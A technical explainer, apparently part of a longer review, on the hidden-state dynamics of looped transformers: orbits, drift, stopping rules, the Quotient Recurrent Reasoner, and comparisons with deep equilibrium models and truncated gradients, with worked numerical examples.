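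The overall amount of rotation does not predict which type a network will be either. Kim measured the size of the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian at the resting state, before any bifurcation. It ranged from 0.067 to 0.140 in fold networks and from 0.098 to 0.190 in Neimark–Sacker networks, so the ranges overlap. Rotation leads to an orbit if it occurs in the direction that loses stability, regardless of how much rotation there is elsewhere.

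### From 16 numbers to 5,280

Kim's results indicate that looped transformers trained to the same perfect accuracy can have different dynamics, depending on their random starting weights. An orbit in a trained model is therefore not, by itself, a sign that the task required one. It could have arisen from the initialisation without increasing the loss.

The results are very weak evidence of how common such accidents are in language models. Finding one in ten networks is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, even among networks of exactly this kind. Huginn differs from them in ways that could matter. It has many interacting tokens, a normalised state and no training penalty on motion. Kim could also increase the evidence gradually and watch the fixed point change, but a prompt can't be adjusted in this way.

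Even among small models, Kim's networks don't show every kind of oscillation. None had an eigenvalue near −1, where a state starts to alternate between two sides, and the closest was 1.72 away. In FPRM, which also has only a few million parameters, the slowest oscillations are almost all of this alternating kind.

To apply Kim's method to a real orbit in Huginn, one could hold the context constant, use a numerical solver to look for a fixed point inside the orbit, and then compute the eigenvalues of the orbiting token's 5,280 × 5,280 block of the Jacobian at that point. If a complex pair has an absolute value slightly above 1 and an angle that matches the orbit's speed, the token is probably producing the orbit itself. If all the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, an earlier token is more likely to be driving it.

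### A four-state cycle that tracks parity

Even a regular pattern that seems to match the task may have no effect on the model's answers. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that reason by feeding a hidden state back in as an extra input token, rather than by looping a block. In one of them, Coconut, the successive states look like a breadth-first search through a graph. A control model without this feedback showed the same pattern. Skipping the extra steps barely changed Coconut's accuracy on the graph problems, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but cut its accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%. The pattern was therefore a poor guide to whether the steps mattered for a task.

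The clearest link between a cycle and a task in a looped transformer comes from Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*. They trained a model with a single looped layer on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. For a string of n bits, they read the answer after n recurrences. They trained the model on strings of up to 21 bits, and it then classified every 40-bit test string correctly.

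Kaissis and colleagues were developing a measure of how much each training example influences each recurrence. On the alternating string 0101…, the influence rose and fell every four recurrences, so they looked at the hidden state of the token that gives the answer. States four recurrences apart had a mean cosine similarity of 0.95. When they sorted the states into four clusters, the model visited the clusters in a fixed order, apart from one repeat at the beginning.

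A simple program would explain the number four. Suppose the loop takes in one bit per recurrence and keeps track of the latest bit and the parity so far. On 0101…, it would pass through

(0, even), (1, odd), (0, odd), (1, even),

and then return to (0, even). The period would come from the combination of the task and this particular input, and an irregular string would send the same program through its four states in an irregular order. Kaissis and colleagues describe the cycle as a finite-state algorithm but don't report which bits each state depends on, so this reading is a guess.

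They tested the cycle's link to the answer by replacing the model's output layer. The replacement finds which of the four cluster centres is nearest to the final state, then looks up the parity for that cluster in a table. They had filled in the table using a few alternating strings. The replacement was right on all the other alternating strings they tried, including some longer than any in training, and on about 93% of the ordinary 40-bit test strings.

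The perfect score on 0101… strings is weaker evidence than the 93% on the 40-bit test set. The parity of 0101… depends only on the remainder when the length is divided by 4, so a state that just counted recurrences in fours, regardless of the bits, would also get every such string right. But the 40-bit strings all have the same length, so a counter would give the same answer every time and be right only about half the time. The 93% score means that the four clusters must contain information about the bits.

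The four clusters don't contain everything the model uses, since its own output layer gets 100%. The experiment replaced only the last step and left the loop unchanged, so it shows only that the final state carries the answer in a form that the clusters mostly capture. To show that the cycle produces the answer, someone would have to move the state from one cluster to another partway through and check whether the final parity changes as predicted.

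*Inside the Loop* (2026) gives evidence of that kind for a different task, in which looped transformers follow a permutation from one item to the next for a given number of hops. In most training runs, models with enough recurrences made about one hop per recurrence. A linear classifier could read the intermediate item from the hidden state, and patching, which copies a state from one forward pass into another, showed that the models used that item. No one has tested the parity cycle this way.

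### Removing an oscillation near the solution

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, intervened directly on oscillations. They studied two models that solve difficult sudoku puzzles by repeatedly updating a hidden state. FPRM has 7 million parameters, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and two modules that update at different rates. Park and Rusch used a numerical solver to find fixed points that decode to the correct solution, and computed the Jacobian at those points.

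They then split a displacement from the fixed point into two parts. The part u lies along the slowest oscillating component, and w is everything else. They chose the coordinates so that, close to the fixed point, u evolves by itself:

uₜ₊₁ = H uₜ
wₜ₊₁ = F wₜ + G uₜ

The matrix H rotates the oscillating part and shrinks it by a factor r. F describes how the remaining part would evolve alone, and G passes the oscillation on to it. Two tokens have the same arrangement when the earlier one affects the later one but not vice versa.

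Park and Rusch's rate-inheritance theorem covers the case in which the oscillation is slower than the rest, so that ρ(F) < r, and in which G and the starting value of u aren't zero. If r is below 1, the rest still goes to zero, but only at the oscillation's rate. The number of recurrences until w stays within a small distance δ of the fixed point is

τ(δ) = log(1/δ) / (−log r) + a term that stays bounded as δ shrinks.

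If r is exactly 1, the rest stays bounded and never settles.

For example, let u and w be single numbers that both start at 1, with H = −0.99, F = 0.5 and G = 0.1. On its own, w would be below 0.001 after 10 recurrences. With the oscillation in u feeding into it, w is still about 0.025 in size after 100 recurrences, and it changes sign at every step.

The number of recurrences needed depends strongly on r. For δ = 0.001, the logarithm of 1/δ is 6.91. Leaving out the bounded term, the state needs about 6.91/0.105 = 66 recurrences with r = 0.9 and about 6.91/0.01005 = 687 with r = 0.99. If the oscillation had r = 0.99 and everything else shrank by at least 10% per recurrence, removing the oscillation would cut the number of recurrences by about nine-tenths.

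To test this in the real models, Park and Rusch let each one run until its state was close to the fixed point. They then halved or removed the oscillating part once, left the rest of the state unchanged, and let the original model continue. They used the Jacobian to predict, without fitting any constants, how the rest of the state would respond and how much sooner it would settle. The measurements matched these predictions in both models. In FPRM, the decoded sudoku stayed the same.

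Removing the oscillating part reduced settling time by less than in the calculation. The median fell from 218 to 162 layer passes (26%) in FPRM and from 768 to 672 (12.5%) in HRM. The other components are nearly as slow, which explains at least some of the shortfall. The median gap between r and ρ(F) was only 0.0176 in FPRM and 0.035 in HRM.

The unchanged answer isn't very surprising, because a state close to a stable fixed point is already heading for the solution, and removing part of the displacement moves it closer. The delay also isn't specific to oscillation, since a slow component with a real, positive eigenvalue would delay the rest of the state in the same way. Park and Rusch say that their decomposition applies to any component. However, they analysed only fixed points where the slowest component oscillates, so the experiment shows what such components do when present but doesn't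 compare them with slow components that don't oscillate.

### Suppressing it earlier

The result was different when Park and Rusch intervened before FPRM had reached its answer. FPRM's oscillation is almost pure alternation, with a median angle of 179.7° per step. From a chosen recurrence onwards, they estimated the alternating direction from the model's recent updates and halved each update's component along it. As a control, they removed about the same amount of movement along a direction that didn't alternate.

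| Intervention in FPRM | Change in puzzles solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation halved, before the answer stabilised | −5.9 points | −13.1 to −0.6 |
| Same amount removed from another direction, before the answer stabilised | −1.1 points | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Alternation halved, after the answer stabilised | 0.0 points | 0.0 to 0.0 |

Suppressing the alternation early therefore made the model worse. The control makes it less likely that any equally large interference would have done the same damage. This is the best direct evidence that an oscillation can contribute to a looped model's computation, but the intervals for the two early interventions overlap, so the true difference between them could be small. Early suppression also delayed the point where the answer stopped changing, so the model may have failed some puzzles because it ran out of recurrences rather than because it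 lost information.

The two experiments also remove slightly different things. Near the solution, Park and Rusch took the direction from the Jacobian at the fixed point and removed the component along it once. Early in the run, the state is far from the fixed point and that Jacobian may not describe its motion, so they estimated a direction from the path and kept suppressing it. Both motions alternate, but they may not be the same component at different times. The safest conclusion is that movement along the alternating direction is useful before FPRM reaches the answer and unnecessary afterward.

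Damping makes oscillations settle whether or not they are useful, so damping every alternation from the start could reduce accuracy. Damping only after the answer stabilises would require a way to detect when that has happened.

### A model that can turn without changing its answer

Park and Rusch responded by designing the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), a model with a kind of rotation that cannot affect its answer. Each token's state consists of complex numbers, and QRR's output depends only on properties that stay the same when all of a token's numbers rotate by the same angle. For instance, if the numbers are 1 and i, rotating both by 30° leaves their lengths and the right angle between them unchanged.

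In symbols, let g be a set of turns, one angle per token, and let T be one recurrence on the state z. QRR satisfies

T(g · z) = g · T(z),

so turning the state before a recurrence has the same effect as turning it afterwards. A displacement in a turning direction therefore only ever produces more displacement in turning directions. In the notation of the theorem, G is zero for this motion, and it can't slow down the rest of the state.

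QRR also needs a different definition of convergence, because its state may satisfy T(z) = g · z, meaning that it keeps turning forever but doesn't otherwise change. Park and Rusch treat all states that differ only by such turns as one state, which mathematicians call taking a quotient. To decide when to stop, the program turns the old state to match the new one as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. A path like this would look like an orbit in a plot, even though the computation has finished by this definition.

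| | QRR | FPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme, solved | 97.9% | 91.5% (83.7% when retrained) |
| Maze-Hard, solved | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Maze-Unique, solved | 97.0% | 94.7% (retrained) |
| Mini-ARC, solved | 62.4% | 57.1% (retrained) |
| Median recurrences before stopping, Sudoku-Extreme | 27 | 122 |
| Median recurrences before stopping, Maze-Unique | 42 | 36 |
| Wrong answer when stopping, Sudoku-Extreme | 0.1% | 8.9% |
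| Median time per run, Sudoku-Extreme | 1.9 s | 5.4 s |

"Retrained" marks results for FPRM models that Park and Rusch trained themselves. QRR's gains are largest on sudoku, where it stops much earlier than FPRM and is almost always right when it stops. Each layer pass takes about 1.5 times as long in QRR, but it needs so many fewer recurrences that it finishes sooner. QRR failed to stop within the limit of 35,000 recurrences on 2% of the sudoku puzzles, whereas FPRM always stopped. The two perform similarly on the mazes.

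The free rotation is responsible for only part of this. QRR also has momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Without momentum, QRR solves 87.8% of the sudoku puzzles, which is below FPRM's published result but above the retrained one. Momentum alone doesn't explain the gain, since FPRM's layers with momentum added solve only 77.0%. Giving all tokens one common angle instead of one each leaves accuracy at 91.3%, but the stopping rule never triggers because tokens keep turning at different rates after the answer is fixed. The separate angles therefore matter most for detecting when the model has finished.

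QRR still has other oscillations, which can affect its answer, but they slow it down less than oscillations slow FPRM. Removing the slowest component shortens QRR's median settling time only from 138 to 130 layer passes. Park and Rusch don't claim that the harmless turns in QRR correspond to the oscillations in FPRM or HRM. QRR shows that a looped transformer can be accurate while its state never comes to rest, but its design guarantees that these turns are harmless, and Huginn has no such guarantee.

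### Huginn's orbits

Nobody appears to have published an intervention on Huginn's orbits, and the oscillations with the best evidence of being useful don't look much like them. The parity model jumps between four clusters in an order that probably depends on the input, and FPRM flips between two sides. HRM's slowest component is more like a smooth orbit, turning by a median of 3.9° per step, or a full turn in about 92 steps. However, Park and Rusch report the early suppression only for FPRM, so the evidence on smooth rotation covers only the stage near the solution, where rotation causes delay.

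Huginn's training also limits how an orbit could be useful. The parity model gives its answer at an exact recurrence, so the answer can depend on the position in the cycle. Huginn was trained at random depths, so a prediction that was good on one side of an orbit and bad on the other would have raised the loss. Training should therefore have favored predictions that are similar throughout the orbit. An orbit could still pass information to later tokens during the loop, or its center or radius could carry information that doesn't depend on the position.

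Slight evidence suggests that Huginn processes arithmetic differently from other problems. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) counted how often the most likely next token changed during 16 recurrences of Huginn. On arithmetic problems, the count rose from 1.3 changes per token with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit numbers. None of the seven other looped models they tested showed such a rise, and Huginn didn't show it on general mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. These changes don't establish that the state orbits, because a state can also pass through regions where different tokens are the most likely as it approaches a fixed point along a gentle curve. At least 98% of Huginn's tokens met the paper's criterion for settling, which is that the last steps are less than a quarter as long as the first.

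One could test this directly with Park and Rusch's design. On arithmetic questions where a token's state clearly orbits, one would estimate the plane of the orbit from the first few turns, then halve the motion in that plane for the remaining recurrences. A control would remove the same amount of motion from another plane. If accuracy fell only in the first case, the orbit would be contributing to accuracy. A simpler check, with no intervention, is to stop the model at opposite sides of the orbit and compare the answers. For an orbit that takes 12 recurrences, one could stop after 32 recurrences and again after 38.

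## Drift, and steps that shrink without settling

A state can also fail to settle without going round anything. Researchers call this drift, but they use the word for four different things:

- A slider in Huginn is a token whose state keeps moving in roughly one direction. Sliders are rare even by comparison with orbits.
- Ouro's state shows no sign of reaching a limit within 128 recurrences, although its steps get smaller.
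- In some loops the length of the state grows without limit.
- In a model with several looped blocks, the state makes a larger jump as it passes from one block to the next. This can happen even if every loop settles.

### Why small steps are not enough

Suppose a state moves in one direction along a line, and its k-th step has length 1/k. The steps shrink towards zero, but their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. It is 5.4 after 128 steps and 7.5 after 1,000, and doubling the number of steps adds about 0.69. If the k-th step were 1/k² instead, the total would never exceed 1.65. At recurrence 128, the step is 0.008 in the first case and 0.00006 in the second, and both look negligible on a plot.

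A loop with fixed weights can produce such a path. For example, the map f(s) = s + exp(−s), starting from 0, gives 1, 1.37, 1.62 and 1.82. The size of step k approaches 1/k as k grows, and the map has no fixed point because exp(−s) is never zero.

A normalised state can't move along a line forever, but it can keep circling more and more slowly. If the k-th recurrence turns the state by 1/k radians, the first full turn takes about 300 recurrences and the second about 161,000. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) applies the convergence-depth test to Huginn. With a threshold of 2%, the circling state would pass that test from about recurrence 50.

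In a loop with fixed weights, the steps of a bounded state can shrink to zero without the state converging only in special cases. Suppose the steps shrink to zero and the state keeps coming back close to some point. The next state is then close to the same point, so the block must map any such point to itself, which makes it a fixed point. A path with vanishing steps can't keep jumping between separate fixed points, so it can fail to converge only if the fixed points form a continuous set, such as a circle. If the fixed points are isolated, the state converges.

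### Ouro beyond four recurrences

In Blayney and colleagues' 128-recurrence runs, the distance between successive states fell to a low level at every layer of Ouro, but the state kept drifting. Ouro's normalised state is bounded, so if its fixed points are isolated, as Labovich's proof suggests for loops without injection, either the steps level off above zero or the state settles, but only after more than 128 recurrences. Running the model for 256 and 512 recurrences would help distinguish these cases, because the distance the state covers in each doubling should eventually fall if it settles.

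These runs are far longer than the four recurrences of normal use. Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro with up to eight, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and OlympiadBench and AIME contain competition problems. The "Thinking" models had further training on written-out reasoning.

| Model and test | 1 recurrence | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
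|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Ouro 2.6B, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 24.3 |

The smaller base model did best with four recurrences on all six of its tests, and with eight it lost 1.9 to 3.0 points. The loss is small compared with the 26 points it gained on MMLU between one recurrence and four. These depths weren't entirely new to the model, which used eight recurrences early in its training.

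The larger reasoning model lost about half its score on AIME. One likely reason is that it has to write a long solution, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it, whereas multiple-choice tests are scored only by comparing the probabilities of given answers. However, Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's answers to harmful requests became safer with more recurrences, including those beyond four.

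Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, tried to prevent the decline. They fine-tuned Ouro 1.4B on mathematics problems and added a penalty on the spectral radius of the loop's Jacobian. Finding the eigenvalues of such a large matrix would take too much computation, so they estimated the radius from how much the Jacobian stretches a single vector. They also varied the number of recurrences at random. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

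| Version of Ouro 1.4B | 2 recurrences | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Penalty and random depth | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

This supports the view that instability contributes to the decline. The penalty and the random depths each slowed the decline when tested separately. The random depths ranged from 1 to 16, and under the stated distribution about one draw in six was eight or more. The stabilised model had therefore been trained at eight recurrences, but it still lost 8.6 points there.

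### When the state keeps growing

A loop without input injection can also drift because its state vector keeps getting longer. Yang and colleagues studied this drift in a one-layer loop that adds four-digit numbers. They trained it with four recurrences and compared twelve arrangements of normalisation.

When the layer normalised only the input to each update, the model stayed accurate slightly beyond four recurrences, but then its state drifted far away and its accuracy collapsed. When the layer also normalised the state after each addition, the state stayed bounded but settled where the answers were wrong.

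Yang and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in one place and linear in another. Linear growth fits the design better, because normalising the input to each update limits the update's length.

Such growth makes both relative step size and cosine similarity misleading. If a state starts at zero and gains one unit per recurrence in the same direction, each step is less than 2% of the state's length after about 50 recurrences.

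Yang and colleagues added the distance between successive states to the loss, but this hardly reduced the drift. Training at random depths was more useful because it kept the model accurate at depths far beyond those used in training, even though the state still drifted. So a growing state doesn't have to ruin the predictions. If the model normalises the state before the output layer, as most transformers do, the growth in length has no direct effect on the prediction. Ouro's normalised state, however, can drift only by changing direction, and the output layer is sensitive to direction.

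### Could a slider count recurrences?

Geiping and colleagues suggested that Huginn could use a slider to count its recurrences. Nothing else in the model provides a count, because the weights and the injected text are the same at every recurrence and only the state can change. Some designs supply the count directly. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), the looped block receives a depth embedding at each step, a vector that marks the current recurrence.

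A count of past recurrences would be only moderately useful to Huginn. Its developers varied the total number at random and gave the model no information about it, so the count could not show how many recurrences remain. It could still help the model do different things in early and late recurrences.

A token at a fixed point can't hold a running count, because its state no longer changes. Since nearly all tokens settle, only a few could keep counting for long, and the rest would have to read the count from them through attention. But a token that responded noticeably to a changing count would keep changing too.

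One way to look for a counter is to train a probe, a simple model that estimates a quantity from the hidden state. The result could easily mislead, because a probe could also succeed on ordinary convergence. If a state's distance from its limit shrinks by 10% per recurrence, the number of recurrences can be worked out from that distance alone. The evidence for a counter would be stronger if a probe trained on the sliders in some texts worked on the sliders in others, but not on tokens that converge equally slowly.

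Even if a probe succeeds, showing that the model uses the count requires an intervention. One could take a slider at recurrence 30, move its state back along the slide to where it was at recurrence 20, and leave everything else unchanged. If the model uses the position as a count, its later attention patterns or predictions should lag by about ten recurrences. A control shift of the same size in another direction shouldn't have this effect.

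No one seems to have published either test on Huginn's sliders. *Inside the Loop* combined probes with interventions in this way, but for permutation tasks. Park and Rusch removed oscillations rather than slides, and they worked with puzzle solvers. They write that it remains unclear how orbits and drifts contribute to reasoning.

The closest evidence comes from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), which ran Huginn for 16 recurrences on 1,000 short passages and calculated average Jacobians from earlier states to later ones. For states equally far apart, the averages from different parts of the run were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. On average, then, the loop responds to a small change in much the same way early and late. If Huginn generally did different things at different recurrences, we would expect a larger difference. The result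 doesn't rule out counters on rare tokens, because a few sliders would hardly affect an average over so much text. Even at this similarity, two matrices of equal norm differ by about 4% of that norm.

Wang and Reid also found that edits to Huginn's state lost their effect within about two recurrences. The model seems to recompute concepts from the injected text at every recurrence rather than store them. A counter can't work this way, because the text is the same at every recurrence, so the state has to carry the count forward. However, their edits were along directions associated with words, and a slider may lie along a different direction where changes last longer.

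### Small steps within loops and jumps between them

*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) uses "drift" to mean movement between separate looped blocks. Huginn has only one looped block, so it can't drift in this sense.

Pappone and colleagues' model has 12 layers in the style of GPT-2, with 768 numbers per token. Layer 4 loops alone, then layers 5 and 6 loop together, then layer 7 loops alone. The other layers run once. During training, each looped group ran for a random number of recurrences, about 12 on average, and received random noise along with its input. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of web text, very little for a language model.

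If xₖ is a token's state after k recurrences in a group, the next step is Δₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ. Pappone and colleagues measured the length of each step and the cosine of the angle between consecutive steps, and averaged both over tokens. In all three groups, the steps shrank quickly within 5 to 10 recurrences. The cosine settled at about 0.5 to 0.65 in checkpoints saved later in training.

Pappone and colleagues describe the steps as increasingly orthogonal. The cosine between consecutive steps fell during training, but it did not reach 0, the value for orthogonal steps. A cosine of 0.5 means a turn of 60°, and 0.65 means a turn of about 49°, so each step still goes partly in the same direction as the one before.

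They interpret these turns as a spiral, and their two-dimensional PCA plots do show tight arcs within each loop. The cosine alone is compatible with several shapes, however, and steps that are two recurrences apart would help to tell them apart:

| Path with turns of 60° | Cosine of consecutive steps | Cosine of steps two apart |
|---|---|---|
| Circle in a plane | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Each turn towards a new perpendicular direction | 0.5 | 0.25 |
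| Zigzag, turning left and right in alternation | 0.5 | 1 |

An average of 0.5 could also come from a mixture of tokens, some moving almost straight and others turning sharply.

To compare the loops with the jumps between them, Pappone and colleagues define the drift-to-loop ratio

DLR = D / [(‖Δ₀‖ + ‖Δ₁‖ + … + ‖Δ_K₋₁‖) / K],

where D is the distance from the last state of one group to the first state of the next, and K is the number of recurrences in the earlier group. The denominator is the average step in that group. The ratio was well above 1 at both boundaries, so the jump between groups is much larger than a typical step inside a loop.

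A high ratio of the jump to the average step doesn't mean that the jump is longer than the whole path inside the loop. Suppose the steps have lengths 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the jump has length 2. The whole path is then about as long as the jump, but the ratio is 5.2 after 5 recurrences, 10 after 10 and 20 after 20, because each additional tiny step lowers the average. Comparing the jump with the total distance covered in the loop would avoid this problem.

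### Three stopping rules

Pappone and colleagues then compared three rules for deciding when a loop should stop, each with a threshold τ between 0.00001 and 0.01. In the second rule, pₖ is the model's prediction after k recurrences.

| Rule | Stop when | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | ‖Δₖ‖ < τ | Fast, but perplexity rises above τ = 0.001 and sharply at 0.01 |
| KL divergence | KL(pₖ ‖ pₖ₋₁) < τ | Perplexity nearly constant, but slower |
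| Acceleration | ‖Δₖ − Δₖ₋₁‖ < τ twice in a row | Perplexity nearly constant; time per token falls from about 580 to 360 ms as τ rises |

The KL rule is slow because it requires computing probabilities for the whole vocabulary after every recurrence, while the other two rules need only the hidden states. Pappone and colleagues conclude that acceleration gives the best balance of speed and quality.

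The comparison may favour acceleration, because only that rule is described as requiring two small values in a row. This requirement makes the model run longer and protects against a single misleading value. Testing the step-size rule with the same requirement would show how much of the advantage comes from acceleration itself.

The simpler rules have worked reasonably well in larger models. Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn when the KL divergence dropped below 0.0005, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only from 5.63 to 5.56. Zhu and colleagues found that the step-size rule, used on Ouro with an average of two to three recurrences, scored within one or two points of a trained stopping mechanism on MMLU. So step size can be a useful signal for when to stop, even in a model whose state never reaches a limit.

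### The rules on ideal paths

Pappone and colleagues argue that acceleration becomes small when a spiral's curvature stabilises. The formulas let us check this on simple paths in which every step has the same length, s. The values below are calculated, not measured from a model.

| Path | Step size | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, 60° per recurrence | s | s |
| Circle, 30° per recurrence | s | 0.52s |
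| Circle, 3.9° per recurrence | s | 0.07s |
| Alternation between two points | s | 2s |
| Straight line | s | 0 |

When a path follows a circle in steps of length s, turning by an angle ω each time, its acceleration (the length of the difference between consecutive steps) is 2s sin(ω/2). At 60°, two consecutive steps and their difference form an equilateral triangle, so acceleration equals step size. It is smaller than the step for turns below 60° and larger for turns above. Acceleration never falls to zero on such a path, although the curvature is constant from the start.

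The turns in Pappone and colleagues' model are close to 60°, so acceleration probably becomes small mainly because the steps shrink. If each step turns 60° and is half as long as the one before, acceleration is 1.7 times the length of the latest step. At the same threshold, the acceleration rule then stops one recurrence later than the step-size rule, and the second check adds another recurrence. This delay could explain at least part of the acceleration rule's better quality at high thresholds.

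The rule works worst on sliders because a state moving in a straight line at constant speed has zero acceleration. The rule therefore stops after the third recurrence, the earliest it can, even though the state is still moving as fast as before.

The acceleration rule also fails when the state approaches a fixed point slowly, as in the earlier example with an eigenvalue of 0.99 and a starting distance of 100 units. With τ = 0.01, the acceleration rule stops after four recurrences, when the state is still 96 units from the fixed point. The step-size rule stops after 460, when the state is about one unit away.

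The KL rule depends on the predictions as well as on the path. If the prediction stays the same round a circle or along a slide, the rule stops the loop while the state is still moving, but stopping early doesn't change the prediction. However, small changes in the prediction can add up in the same way as steps of 1/k, so a small KL divergence between two successive recurrences doesn't guarantee that the current prediction is close to the final one.

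## Comparison with deep equilibrium models

A looped model's prediction depends on where its state is when the loop stops, whereas a deep equilibrium model (DEQ) outputs the fixed point itself, regardless of the path taken to reach it. Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced DEQs in *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) after observing that when a sequence model reuses the same block at every layer, its state tends to approach a fixed point as the number of layers grows. They proposed solving for that point directly instead of running the layers one after another.

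### Finding the fixed point with a solver

For an input x, the output of a DEQ is the state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x),

where f is a block such as a transformer layer. Put differently, z* is a root of g(z) = f(z, x) − z, meaning a state at which g is zero. Newton's method could find it but would need the inverse of a huge Jacobian at every step. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which estimates the inverse from how g changed over the previous steps. The solver starts from zero and stops when g is close enough to zero or the number of steps reaches a limit.

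In the earlier example f(z) = 0.5z + 3, a loop that starts at 0 approaches the fixed point at 6 but never reaches it. Broyden's method, which looks for a zero of g(z) = f(z) − z, begins with the same step, to 3. A straight line through the two known values, g(0) = 3 and g(3) = 1.5, reaches zero at 6, so the second step lands exactly on the fixed point, though curved functions take more steps.

A solver can also reach fixed points that a loop can't. The map f(z) = 2z − 6 also has a fixed point at 6, but its slope is 2, so a loop moves away from 6 unless it starts there. Broyden's method, starting from 0, reaches 6 in two steps, going first to −6 and then to 6. A DEQ is therefore equivalent to an infinitely deep looped network only if the fixed point is stable.

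Plain looping can serve as the solver if f is a contraction, meaning it always brings two states closer together by at least a constant factor. The loop then converges to z* from any starting state. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the number of iterations depends on the rate of contraction and the difficulty of the input.

Bai and colleagues tested DEQs on WikiText-103, a language modelling benchmark made from Wikipedia articles. The DEQs matched or slightly outperformed ordinary models with a similar number of parameters, and needed up to 88% less memory.

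### A gradient that doesn't use the path

A DEQ saves memory by computing gradients from the fixed-point equation. It doesn't need to store the state after every layer and work backwards through all of them, as ordinary training does.

Take f(z) = az + w, where w is a weight to be learned and the slope a is constant. At the fixed point, z* = az* + w. If w changes a little, both sides of this equation must change by the same amount, so

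dz*/dw = a · dz*/dw + 1, and therefore dz*/dw = 1/(1 − a).

With a = 0.5 and w = 3, the derivative of the fixed point z* with respect to w is 2, so raising w to 3.1 moves the fixed point from 6 to 6.2. If the target is 7 and the loss is (z* − 7)²/2, the derivative of the loss with respect to z* is 6 − 7 = −1. Its derivative with respect to w is therefore −2, and training should increase w. The calculation needs only the fixed point and the slope of the map at that point.

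With many dimensions and weights θ, the same argument, an application of the implicit function theorem, gives

dℓ/dθ = (dℓ/dz*) (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ,

where ℓ is the loss and J is the Jacobian of f at z*. Bai and colleagues avoid computing the inverse by solving a system of linear equations, again with Broyden's method. They describe the gradient as taken "without regard for the solution path".

The formula causes problems when the slope is close to 1, as the table shows for w = 3. For a model that runs as a loop and has already settled, the last two columns give the shares of the full derivative that come from the last eight recurrences and from the last one alone.

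| Slope a | Fixed point | dz*/dw | Share from last 8 recurrences | Share from last recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 99.6% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 | 57% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 100 | 7.7% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

At a slope of 0.99, changing w by 0.01 moves the fixed point by 1. Small errors in the slope also greatly change the derivative of the fixed point with respect to w, which is 67 for an estimated slope of 0.985 and 200 for 0.995. At a slope of exactly 1 there is no fixed point. At 1.01 a solver can find one at −300, but the derivative has changed sign and is now −100.

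The residual, the size of g(z), also becomes less informative. It equals the length of the next step a loop would take, so it can be small while the state is still far from the fixed point, as with convergence depth.

The implicit gradient can stay small as a loop loses stability and begins to orbit its fixed point. With a slope of −0.99, a loop converges as slowly as with 0.99, but the derivative is only 1/1.99, or about 0.5. In the two-dimensional spiral with a turn of 30°, (I − J)⁻¹ stretches vectors by a factor of only 1.9 when ρ reaches 1 and the loop starts to circle forever.

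DEQs were hard to keep stable during training. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) addressed this with a penalty on the Jacobian, and *Quantum Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024) describes such regularisation as important for keeping the root-finder stable. Yang and colleagues apply a similar idea to a looped language model, Ouro, by penalising its spectral radius.

### Random depths and short gradients in Huginn

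Huginn's training never solves for a fixed point, and its loss depends only on the prediction after a random number of recurrences. Geiping and colleagues drew this number from a distribution that puts roughly nine in ten draws between 12 and 70. They computed gradients through only the last eight recurrences and treated the state before them as a constant, so training with 100 recurrences needs no more memory than training with 20. The prelude still receives a gradient at every training step, because its output enters the loop at each recurrence.

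This truncated gradient is closely related to the implicit one. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient through the last eight recurrences is

1 + a + a² + … + a⁷ = (1 − a⁸)/(1 − a).

As the number of terms grows, the sum approaches 1/(1 − a), the derivative for the DEQ. The two methods therefore give almost the same gradient where Huginn's state settles quickly, but the truncated gradient is much smaller where it settles slowly, as the table shows. The truncated gradient is then less accurate but safer, since it can't exceed 8 for slopes between 0 and 1.

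The short window also means that no gradient connects a recurrence with a prediction more than eight recurrences later. If an orbit takes 12 recurrences, the window covers only two-thirds of a turn. Training can still change how far the state turns at each step, because all recurrences share their weights, but the gradient doesn't directly reflect how the start of a turn affects its end.

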